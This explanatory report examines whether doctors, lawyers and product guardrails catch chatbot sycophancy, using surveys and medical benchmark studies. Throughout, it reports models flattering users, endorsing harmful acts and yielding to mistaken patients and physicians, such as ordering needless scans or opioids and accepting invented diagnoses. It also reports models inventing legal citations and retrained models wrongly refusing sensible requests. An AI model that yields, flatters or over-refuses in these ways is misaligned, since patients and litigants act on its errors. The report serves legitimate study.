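# Professional oversight and product guardrails as checks on chatbot sycophancy

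## What is chatbot sycophancy, and why are professionals and guardrails expected to contain it?

Chatbot sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, flatter or give way to its user at the expense of accuracy. This often does little damage, as when a chatbot overpraises a poem. It is more worrying when someone asks about a medical treatment, a lawsuit or a pension, because they may act on a mistake the chatbot has endorsed.

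A common reply is that, in those cases, doctors, lawyers and financial advisers check what a chatbot has written before it affects a patient or client, and the companies that sell chatbots build safeguards into them. This view is reasonable, but it rests on several assumptions, any of which could fail while the others hold.

### Agreement, invention and false certainty

Most early research looked at agreement with explicit claims, such as a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) add what they call social sycophancy, which is affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. A model can flatter a user this way even while contradicting their literal statement, for example by telling a user who writes "I think I did something wrong"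 that they did what was right for them. An atlas can show that Nice is not the capital of France, but there is no comparable reference for whether someone treated a sister-in-law badly.

Professional work mostly involves factual sycophancy. In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor late in her shift sees a man with chest pain and shortness of breath. She types his symptoms and test results into a chatbot, adds that she suspects pneumonia, and asks for an opinion. The chatbot agrees and lists the findings that fit. She signs the note and sends him home with antibiotics, but he actually has a blood clot in his lung.

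The chatbot's answer is sycophantic if the same model, given the same findings without her suspicion, would have raised the possibility of a clot. Fabrication is a different fault, in which the model invents a fact, such as a treatment guideline that does not exist. It can do this even when the user has expressed no opinion. Overconfidence is a mismatch between how sure a model sounds and how often it is right. An overconfident model fails to meet the standard statisticians call calibration, which Gitau (2026) explains in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*. Among all the answers to which a calibrated model assigns 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Gitau's example is an image classifier that puts the odds at 52% for one type of bone marrow cell and 48% for another, then reports only the likelier type, even though a patient's cancer diagnosis may depend on that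 cell.

These faults can also occur together, as when a model invents a guideline that supports a doctor's suggestion of pneumonia and cites it with complete confidence. But they need different checks. Anyone with library access can look up a guideline, while sycophancy is harder to detect because a single answer seldom reveals it. "This looks like pneumonia" reads the same whether the model based it on the findings or on the doctor's hint.

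### Why training rewards agreement

Much of chatbot sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, briefly describes the procedure. The company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses with a set of reward signals, and updates the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Some signals track whether an answer is correct or safe. Others track whether users like it, and a user may give the same rating to an answer because it is right or because it takes their side. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated sycophantic responses roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality than responses that told them they were wrong. Unless another signal counteracts this preference, each round of training moves the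 model slightly towards agreement. A reply to the study in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference".

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model pushed back less, and it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

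OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, giving more weight to the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The company noticed and reversed the error within days, which is a fair reason for optimism, but its expert testers had already partly spotted the problem before launch.

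GPT-4o was one product of one company. For a wider measure, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This number is easy to misread. It is a gap in percentage points, and it appears to be the average of results from three quite different sets of material:

- The researchers took 3,027 general requests for advice, which came with answers from Reddit users or professional columnists. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48 points more often than the humans did.
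- They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had answered yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human rate is zero by construction.
- They took 6,560 statements that mention harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47%. The study gives no human rate for these, so the average in effect treats it as zero.

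The advice questions make the fairest comparison. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that among responses that took a clear side, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time and models 77% to 94%. That is about twice as often or more, which sounds worse than "49% more". But these rates leave out the answers that took no clear side, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers to the advice questions. When every response is counted, two of the smaller models explicitly endorsed the user a little less often than people did, and the other nine did so more often. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced, and the questions concerned private life. Separate experiments have tested how models treat a mistaken doctor.

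The *Science* article also reports how agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose model took the other side, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so the effect of flattery alone may be smaller. In a second experiment, participants who believed that a response came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed that a person had written it, but sycophancy swayed both groups about equally, so wariness apparently does not protect people from it. These participants were laypeople judging their own quarrels, with no training in the matter and no duty to anyone else. Professionals have both, and the optimistic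 reply starts from that difference.

### What counts as a check

Professional oversight means that a qualified person reviews a model's output and is answerable for the result. A guardrail is a safeguard built into the product: a refusal the company has trained into the model, a filter on its output, a banner with a crisis line number, or a restriction to certain sources. A guardrail can operate in every conversation and costs almost nothing per use, but in a medical conversation it has no information about the patient beyond what the user has typed. A doctor can examine the patient, but perhaps only for a few minutes.

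A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve an output, or can stop it, before it takes effect. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the phrase more strictly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reserve it for systems in which a human reviews and approves every decision.

Such an arrangement can fail through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, or through rubber-stamping, which means approving output without examining it enough to find an error. The two overlap, but a reviewer can rubber-stamp a file she distrusts because two hundred more are waiting. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, links automation bias particularly to time pressure and heavy workloads. It notes that hospitals often bring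 in AI tools to reduce workloads, but clinicians get that benefit only if they spend less effort on review. AHRQ also lists confirmation bias, which means favouring information that fits what one already believes. It warns that clinicians may check an AI output less carefully when it matches their own suspicion, as in the example of the doctor who suspects pneumonia.

### The optimistic reply as four premises

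The strongest form of the reply requires only that the model and the doctor, both fallible, make mistakes on different cases. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and a doctor working alone would also be wrong in 10%. If their errors are independent, meaning that they coincide no more often than chance predicts, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. In the other 9% of cases where the model is wrong, the doctor has the right answer and can overrule it. The figures are hypothetical, but the logic is sound, and it explains why a second opinion is worth having. A guardrail that stops some of the remaining errors reduces the total further.

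For this to work in practice, four things have to be true:

1. High-stakes advice reaches a professional or a guardrail before anyone acts on it (coverage).
2. The checker can see the error, given the information at hand (catch rate).
3. The checker does not make the same error as the model (independence).
4. The checker has the time, the power and the motive to act on what they see.

There is a decent case for each. Licensing rules reserve much high-stakes work for qualified people, so a chatbot's suggestion about a prescription drug normally has to pass through someone entitled to prescribe it. Professionals also have information that the model lacks, since the doctor can listen to the man's chest, ask about his recent long flight and order a scan. As for independence, there is some reason to expect different mistakes, because a model is trained on text and a doctor learns largely from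 patients. And professionals can lose their licences or be sued for malpractice if they give bad advice, and they owe their clients duties that no software vendor owes its users.

The premises also depend on one another. The share of all errors stopped is roughly coverage (the share of high-stakes uses that reach a check) multiplied by the catch rate (the share of errors that the check finds and corrects). If both are 90%, the check stops about 81% of errors. The catch rate depends on independence and time, so it can vary even for the same reviewer. A doctor might spot nine out of ten invented drug doses but miss most of the errors that began as her own idea.

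Her case passes the coverage test, since a licensed physician read all of the output. She had the power to order a scan and every professional reason to want the right answer. The doubtful premise is independence. She wrongly suspected pneumonia before the chatbot did, and when both get a case wrong (a shared error), the second opinion has added nothing. An optimist could reply that she might well have signed the same note without the chatbot. If so, the chatbot missed a chance to correct her but did no further harm, provided its agreement did not also lead her to skip the scan.

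### Who relies on this reasoning

Few people have defended the four premises as a set, and fewer with sycophancy in mind. Institutions tend to assume them in passing, in policies and guidance. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to a general theory. They expect that "human control will remain central to AI deployment", and they describe existing institutional controls, from financial controls to safety regulation, as "multiple layers of protection against catastrophic misalignment". Misalignment here means an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer or user, so applying their argument to a chatbot that agrees too readily extends it. They also give a reason to believe in coverage, because they find that organisations adopt AI slowly wherever errors have serious consequences, often under regulatory oversight.

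Narayanan and Kapoor, however, give little support to the optimist's hope that a doctor who signs each note will contain sycophancy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they warn that having a human approve every output usually either turns the human into "a rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. They put more faith in audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and expect market forces to bring about much of this control because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Sycophancy is a hard case for that expectation. Customers notice when a self-driving car crashes, but participants in the *Science* experiments preferred the model that misled them and were more willing to return to it. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow for such markets, contrasting transport with social media, where harms are difficult to trace to the product and where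 they think the market arguably failed.

Model makers rely on professionals more directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid anyone to build or offer a tool that gives others tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also ban automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in medicine, law, insurance, credit and several other areas. An older policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more exact about who checks and when, requiring businesses to have any legal, medical or financial content for consumers "reviewed by a qualified professional in that field prior to dissemination". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 kept the requirement for human-in-the-loop oversight of high-risk uses, but only for output that consumers see, which excludes tools that one business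 supplies to another. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still included the requirements for high-risk uses in June 2026.

Health bodies take a similar view but express more doubt. AHRQ says that when an AI tool flags a possible cancer or drafts a message to a patient, "the clinician becomes the final filter", which ideally offers "the best of both worlds". It adds that this relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers, which they are not always. Gitau quotes and endorses the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", but spends most of a section on how automation bias undermines it. The European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, including diagnostic ones.

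These statements assign someone the job of checking but don't include any measure of how often that person catches the problem. Perhaps a policy or principle can do no more. The companies also have their own reason to assign the job to others. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* saw an earlier version of OpenAI's rule largely as a way to move responsibility onto users. One of them, Brenda Leong of the firm ZwillGen, said people must understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

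The earlier rule did not stop the chatbot from answering. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients in 2025, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, that users could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice as before. The current wording is narrower still, since it covers people who build or offer tools for others. A business that sells a diagnostic assistant has to involve a licensed professional, but a woman does not have to involve one when she describes her own chest pain to ChatGPT and mentions that it is probably just heartburn.

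## How much high-stakes advice passes through a professional at all?

Many people do what that woman does. OpenAI says more than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information each day, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), and more than 230 million do so each week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Both figures are worldwide and date from January 2026, when ChatGPT had a little over 800 million regular users. It has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so the current health figures are probably higher.

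Many of these questions carry little risk. People ask ChatGPT to explain medical bills and compare insurance plans, for example. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a late-2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among those who had asked AI about health in the past 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58% about physical symptoms.

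People also take personal problems to chatbots. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and that half of those talk through personal problems or feelings with it. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly half of 3,800 people polled, aged 11 to 25, had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. In the same poll, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist.

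### Four routes from a chatbot to a decision

How much a professional can do about a wrong answer depends on where, if anywhere, that professional comes in.

| Route | Example | What the professional sees |
|---|---|---|
| No professional | A man asks whether he can stop his blood pressure tablets, and stops | Nothing |
| A professional later | A woman asks about her chest pain and visits her doctor a week afterwards | The patient and her account, but not necessarily the chat |
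| A professional's own tool | A hospital doctor asks a chatbot for a second opinion | The patient and the whole answer |
| Required approval | Software drafts a message to a patient, and a doctor must approve it | The draft, before the patient does |

The argument that professionals will catch a chatbot's sycophantic advice holds when they use the chatbot themselves or must approve its output, because a qualified person reads the output before it affects anyone. The argument holds only partly when the user sees a professional later. A doctor can still examine the patient, but she cannot correct an answer she never sees, and the patient may already have acted on it. For users who consult no professional, the product's guardrails are the only check.

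### What people do after the chatbot answers

The health research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed US adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health advice, the figure was 42%. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among people under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked without following up, which is more than half of those who had asked.

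If every follow-up counts as a check and professionals catch 90% of the errors that reach them, they would stop about 52% of errors in physical health advice and 38% in mental health advice. They would stop 81% if 90% of the advice reached them. The 52% and 38% figures are probably too high, since some people see a doctor only after acting on the advice. However, many who did not follow up had no need to. About one in five US adults told KFF that they had used AI to explain a test, a lab result or a diagnosis, and someone who only wants a word on a lab report explained can reasonably skip the follow-up.

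Gallup asked more directly whether AI advice had kept people from a healthcare visit they would otherwise have made. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the full question. Fourteen percent of recent users said yes. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million users reported in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) would be about 9 million. The two totals are hard to reconcile, so the percentage is the safer number to use. Some of the skipped visits were no doubt unnecessary, and skipping them saved time and money.

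Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. For them, the chatbot's answer partly determines whether a professional checks its advice, so it is misleading to treat the share of advice that professionals check as fixed.

In a hypothetical case, a hundred people with a dangerous condition describe their symptoms to a chatbot, which tells 80 of them to see a doctor and wrongly reassures the other 20. Of the 80, 72 see a doctor, but only four of the 20 do. Doctors therefore see 76% of all the patients but only 20% of those the chatbot misled. The numbers are invented, but a similar gap will appear whenever people are influenced by what a chatbot tells them.

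Wrong reassurance is also a real risk. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's health product underrated the urgency of 52% of serious emergencies. Sycophancy adds to the danger for people who hope that nothing is wrong, because the chatbot may agree with a harmless explanation they suggest themselves, as the woman does when she mentions heartburn.

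### Patients who arrive convinced

Many users do reach a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users had used AI for their own research before a visit. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* quotes Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, who loves it when patients come in with "more evolved questions than they used to have". But Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a patient who arrives already sure of a wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to change the patient's mind as well as find the right diagnosis.

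The evidence comes from two experiments on skin disease, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the details. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI classifier, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the classifier's verdict and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. GPT-4V had to explain the classifier's verdict even when that verdict was wrong.

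The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the verdict was right, compared with 8.6 for the verdict alone, and lowered it by 21.1 points when the verdict was wrong, compared with 14.6. GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often relied on ambiguous ones. For example, when the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Lay people could not easily tell that such explanations were misleading. Yet Good Morning America, citing a separate KFF study, reported that 56% of Americans who use chatbots for health at least monthly are confident that they can tell true from false in the answers.

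None of this was strictly sycophancy, because GPT-4V was defending a classifier's opinion, not the user's. But a chatbot that agrees with a patient's guess similarly makes a fluent case for an answer someone else has already chosen. The patient may also be more inclined to believe the answer because they thought of it first.

Doctors did better in the other experiment, in which 153 primary care physicians named their top three diagnoses from a photograph, with AI suggestions that were right about 79% of the time. The suggestions raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 11.5% to about 33%, and wrong suggestions made almost no difference. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports lead author Orson Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same text to form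 an initial opinion.

The contrast between the groups supports the optimistic view less firmly than it appears to. The groups did different tasks, and doctors who are right 11.5% of the time on their own cannot lose 21 percentage points of accuracy. If a doctor would have misread a photograph anyway, following a wrong suggestion does not lower her measured accuracy. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

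The timing of the AI's suggestion also mattered. Xu and colleagues counted the participants who gave correct answers only where the AI was correct. Among doctors given written explanations, this group was 19 percentage points larger when the AI's suggestion came before the doctor's own judgement. A patient who opens the appointment with "ChatGPT says it's eczema" puts the doctor in a similar position. It is unknown whether the effect carries over, because the doctors in the experiment saw photographs rather than patients. They also lacked a doctor's main advantages over a chatbot, which are the medical history and the physical examination.

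### When the first professional is the judge

People who go to court without a lawyer have nobody to check a chatbot's work before they file it. By 17 May 2026, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* had collected 1,455 decisions dealing with AI-invented material, typically citations to cases that do not exist. Courts have fined lawyers for this, but self-represented litigants also appear among the early cases. Each entry states who used the AI, and three of five entries dated April to June 2023 concern people without a lawyer. Five cases are too few to estimate the overall share of self-represented litigants.

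Even an exact share would not measure how much high-stakes advice passes through a professional, because the database mostly holds fabrications that a court noticed and leaves out all the advice that never led to a lawsuit.

In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, in Maine, a self-represented litigant relied on made-up case law. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees and costs. In Western Australia, a man named Nash, also without a lawyer, lost his appeal after citing authorities that the Court of Appeal found to be fictitious. In both cases, the professional who caught the error was a judge, who had to decide the case and could not advise the litigant. Such a check protects the court and the opposing party much more than it protects the person who trusted the chatbot.

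Invented citations are also among the easiest legal errors to find. Suppose a tenant is wrongly convinced that his landlord has broken the lease, a chatbot agrees, and he stops paying rent. No fake citation exposes the mistake, and the first lawyer to hear of it may be the landlord's. Bad financial advice can stay hidden even longer, because people don't file their pension choices with a court.

### Compared with no advice at all

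A defender of the optimistic reply can fairly object that many of these people had no professional to turn to. About 7 in 10 health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Healthcare Dive. Among recent users in Gallup's survey, 14% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, 16% because they could not get access to a provider, and 21% because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. Cost was a reason for 32% of those in households earning under $24,000 a year and 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. For someone who cannot afford a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine, a relative or nothing, so it makes little sense to compare the chatbot with a doctor.

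By that measure, the chatbot may well do better. Despite their deference to the AI, lay people in the skin experiment were right 75.8% of the time with it and 69.7% without it. Most of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point. The AI mainly reduced false alarms, which is a real benefit, but it hardly helped people recognise cancer.

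The benefit also depends on how often the AI is right. Lay people gained 13.4 points from a correct verdict and lost 21.1 from a wrong one, so a classifier with written explanations has to be right about 61% of the time before it helps them on balance. The one in the experiment was right 83% of the time, and a good chatbot may exceed 61% on many everyday questions.

This is a strong argument for letting people use chatbots, but it doesn't support the claim that professionals contain the errors, because it applies to people who have no professional helping them. It also assumes that the AI is equally accurate for everyone, as the classifier was in the experiment. A sycophantic chatbot is less accurate for users who start with a wrong guess than for those who start with a right one, so it is less likely to correct the people who most need it.

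## How readily do models give way to a mistaken doctor, lawyer or patient?

How much a user's wrong guess worsens a model's answer depends on the model, the kind of mistake and how strongly the user insists on it. Researchers have measured this mostly in medicine, and their results range from models that never give way to models that always do. They usually add a mistaken opinion or demand to a case and check whether the model's answer moves towards it.

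### Requests that make no sense

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models would comply with requests based on an error they had the knowledge to spot. The requests covered 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, and the models could match such names almost perfectly. The researchers told each model that the brand-name drug had new side effects and asked for a letter urging people to take the generic instead. The letter would mislead its readers, since the two are the same drug. OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each complied all 50 times. Of Meta's two Llama 3 models, the smaller complied 47 times and the larger 29 times (58%). Mass General Brigham's press release, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, gives the lowest compliance rate as 42%,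 but in the paper that is the share of requests the larger Llama model refused.

A brand can have a fault that its generic lacks, such as a contaminated batch, so the request is slightly less unreasonable than it seems. Still, the models mostly did better once the researchers changed the instructions. Telling them that they were free to refuse raised refusals to 62% for GPT-4o and 64% for GPT-4, though it hardly affected the Llama models. When the researchers also reminded the models to recall the drug names before answering, both GPT models refused 94% of requests, with the correct explanation each time. The smaller Llama model also began to refuse, but in 66% of cases it refused without pointing out that the drugs were the same, which would leave a user's mistake uncorrected. The reminder is hard to use outside an experiment, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to know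 in advance which fact the user will get wrong.

The researchers also gave two of the models further training (fine-tuning) on 300 examples of well-explained refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the examples. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100% and the smaller Llama model's from 30% to 99%, with the right reason in 79% and 70% of cases. But the retrained models also refused some sensible requests. In a test that included real drug recalls, GPT-4o mini complied with 15 of 20 requests and the Llama model with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance. The refusals seem a serious drawback for a tool in daily clinical use, although 20 requests are too few to measure their rate well.

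All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are better at rejecting made-up claims. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted they had an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome". Claude Sonnet 5 never made the invented disease its leading diagnosis, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations. Free users of Claude and ChatGPT got these two models at the time. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, accepted the invented disease half the time.

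### Plausible mistakes and repeated doubt

The more useful part of this experiment concerns plausible mistakes, because doctors seldom suspect a disease that doesn't exist. Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked for the five most likely diagnoses, in order. Another model then played a patient who pressed a mistaken belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. The plausible mistakes were wrong options that came with the original cases, roughly like suspecting pneumonia in a man who has a clot in his lung. The nine models adopted these beliefs in 32.1% of conversations on average, with Sonnet 5 doing so in 10.7% and Luna in 15.7%.

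Models also gave way without adopting the patient's idea. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the near-miss conversations, so in about a quarter of all these conversations it moved to a disease the patient had not suggested. A patient who voiced mild doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases are hard and a model's first diagnosis is often wrong, but the patient had given the model no new reason to reconsider.

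In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how long ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep to their answers when challenged. They used four increasingly forceful challenges: mild confusion, a restated misconception, a personal anecdote and open scepticism about the AI. The test set contained 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 research questions with the answer yes, no or maybe.

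The study's measure, Resistance, is the share of cases in which the model has kept its first answer through a given number of challenges. This gives four numbers per model, which can show differences that an average hides. Suppose one model keeps every diagnosis through two challenges and drops them all at the third, while another drops half at the first challenge and never drops the rest. The turning point is the challenge at which a model first changes its answer, and the study counts it as 5 if the answer never changes. Both models therefore have an average turning point of 3, but Resistance is 100, 100, 0 and 0% for the first model and 50% throughout for the second. Counting reversals at the end would also distinguish the two models, but it would not show when the reversals happened.

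It matters when a model gives way, because a busy doctor may express doubt once and move on. After the first and mildest challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had kept 99.1% of its diagnoses and GPT-5 93.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept only 44.1%. After all four challenges, they had kept 91.9%, 83.3% and 16.1%, respectively. Most models did far worse on the research questions, where no OpenAI model kept as much as a fifth of its answers to the end. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since a move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a reversal, while a new diagnosis counted only if it contradicted or opposed the old one.

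Resistance is also an imperfect measure, because a model that starts with a wrong answer and never changes it scores 100%. Kim and colleagues therefore separated right first answers from wrong ones on the research questions. GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones, and only Sonnet 4.5 kept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The OpenAI models also tended to choose "maybe" and keep it. If "maybe" was usually wrong, that habit would produce some of the gap even if the models had no tendency to defend their errors.

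The set-up has weaknesses too. The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to write the challenges and judge the replies, although it was also one of the ten models they tested. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead, they counted fewer reversals, but the three companies ranked in the same order. They ran the Claude models without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, and this may have worsened those models' results.

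### Patients who insist

In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient. The patient kept demanding a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. Clinical guidelines advise against all three. Each model's instructions included the relevant guideline and a reminder that patient satisfaction was important, and each conversation ran for ten exchanges.

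Across 1,425 conversations, the rate at which models gave in to the patient ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. The patient got the CT scan in 44.0% of conversations, the antibiotics in 37.9% and the opioids in 27.2%. GPT-5 never prescribed the opioids or the antibiotics but ordered the scan 52% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that the harms of opioids are vivid and prominent in the text that models learn from, while those of a needless scan are diffuse and delayed. The patient's tactic made little difference, as fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertion and appeals to medical studies each succeeded 35% to 39% of the time.

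A model's capability was a poor predictor of whether it held firm. GPT-5 mini gave in 46.7% of the time, while the older, smaller GPT-4.1 nano gave in 9.3% of the time, though the researchers did not formally test the link. A panel of three models judged the conversations. Its scoring looks sound, since two physicians who read 95 of them agreed with the panel almost every time on whether the tested model had given in.

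In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 five-turn dialogues in which a user defends an unsafe idea about medication, self-care or whether to seek help. The 20 models, most of them downloadable, agreed with the unsafe idea in only 5.9% of their first replies, but in 58.5% after the user appealed to personal experience and 75.7% by the fifth turn. They did worst when the user played down symptoms, such as a woman who attributed her chest pain to heartburn. GPT-5.4 mini did best, with 21.9% of its replies unsafe, but half of its conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. The user's lines were scripted to get more forceful regardless of the model's answers, which is harsher than most real conversations.

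Adding an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic to the prompt cut unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports substantial reductions from a defensive prompt and from fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that prompts alone may not be reliable, since all of their models had been told the guideline.

The studies disagree about individual models. Four models appear in both Kim and colleagues' diagnostic test and Peng and colleagues' emergency test:

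| Model | Kept its diagnosis through four challenges (Kim and colleagues) | Withheld the unneeded scan or drug (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 100% |

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, offer a possible explanation for why the model that came last in one test came first in the other. They tested eleven models on 240 moral questions, comparing a user who states the opposite view with one who merely disputes the answer. They measured how much more often each model changed its answer than in the same conversation without the user's remark. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the share of answers GPT-5 mini changed by 38.1 percentage points, while a hesitant challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 2.9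 and 15.2 points. Across models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

The eleven models did not include Sonnet 4.5, and the questions were moral rather than medical. But the same pattern would fit the table, because Kim and colleagues opened with vague doubt, while Peng and colleagues' patient made a definite demand that a written guideline ruled out. A hospital that chose its model from either column alone could choose badly. Huang and Zhang also found that both kinds of pressure succeeded nearly 40 percentage points more often on questions where the model's own answers were split. If this is also true in medicine, models give way most easily in uncertain cases, where doctors are most likely to want a second opinion.

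### Does a medical title make models yield more?

The downloadable models that researchers have tested give way more often to users who claim to be physicians than to those who claim to be laypeople. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave five such models 500 medical questions from US government health websites. When a model answered correctly, a user contradicted it with a false claim and claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. The models gave up the right answer in 9.0% of cases for physicians, 8.2% for medical students, 5.8% for nurses and 5.1% for laypeople. After allowing for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimated that the odds of giving way (the chance of yielding divided by the chance of holding firm) were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson.

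This is a problem for professional oversight, because the model defers most to the person whose job is to catch its errors. But the overall rates are low, and the pattern varies between models. One Qwen model yielded to 0.9% of laypeople and 5.1% of physicians, while a Mistral model yielded most to medical students. The experiment did not include the commercial models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it is unclear how much a user's stated profession affects them.

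Putting the verified answer into the model's instructions, as a hospital tool that looks up trusted sources might, lowered the rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%. The models gave way less often when a doctor backed up the challenge with fabricated sources than when the doctor cited none, apparently because they spent more of their reasoning on examining the claim.

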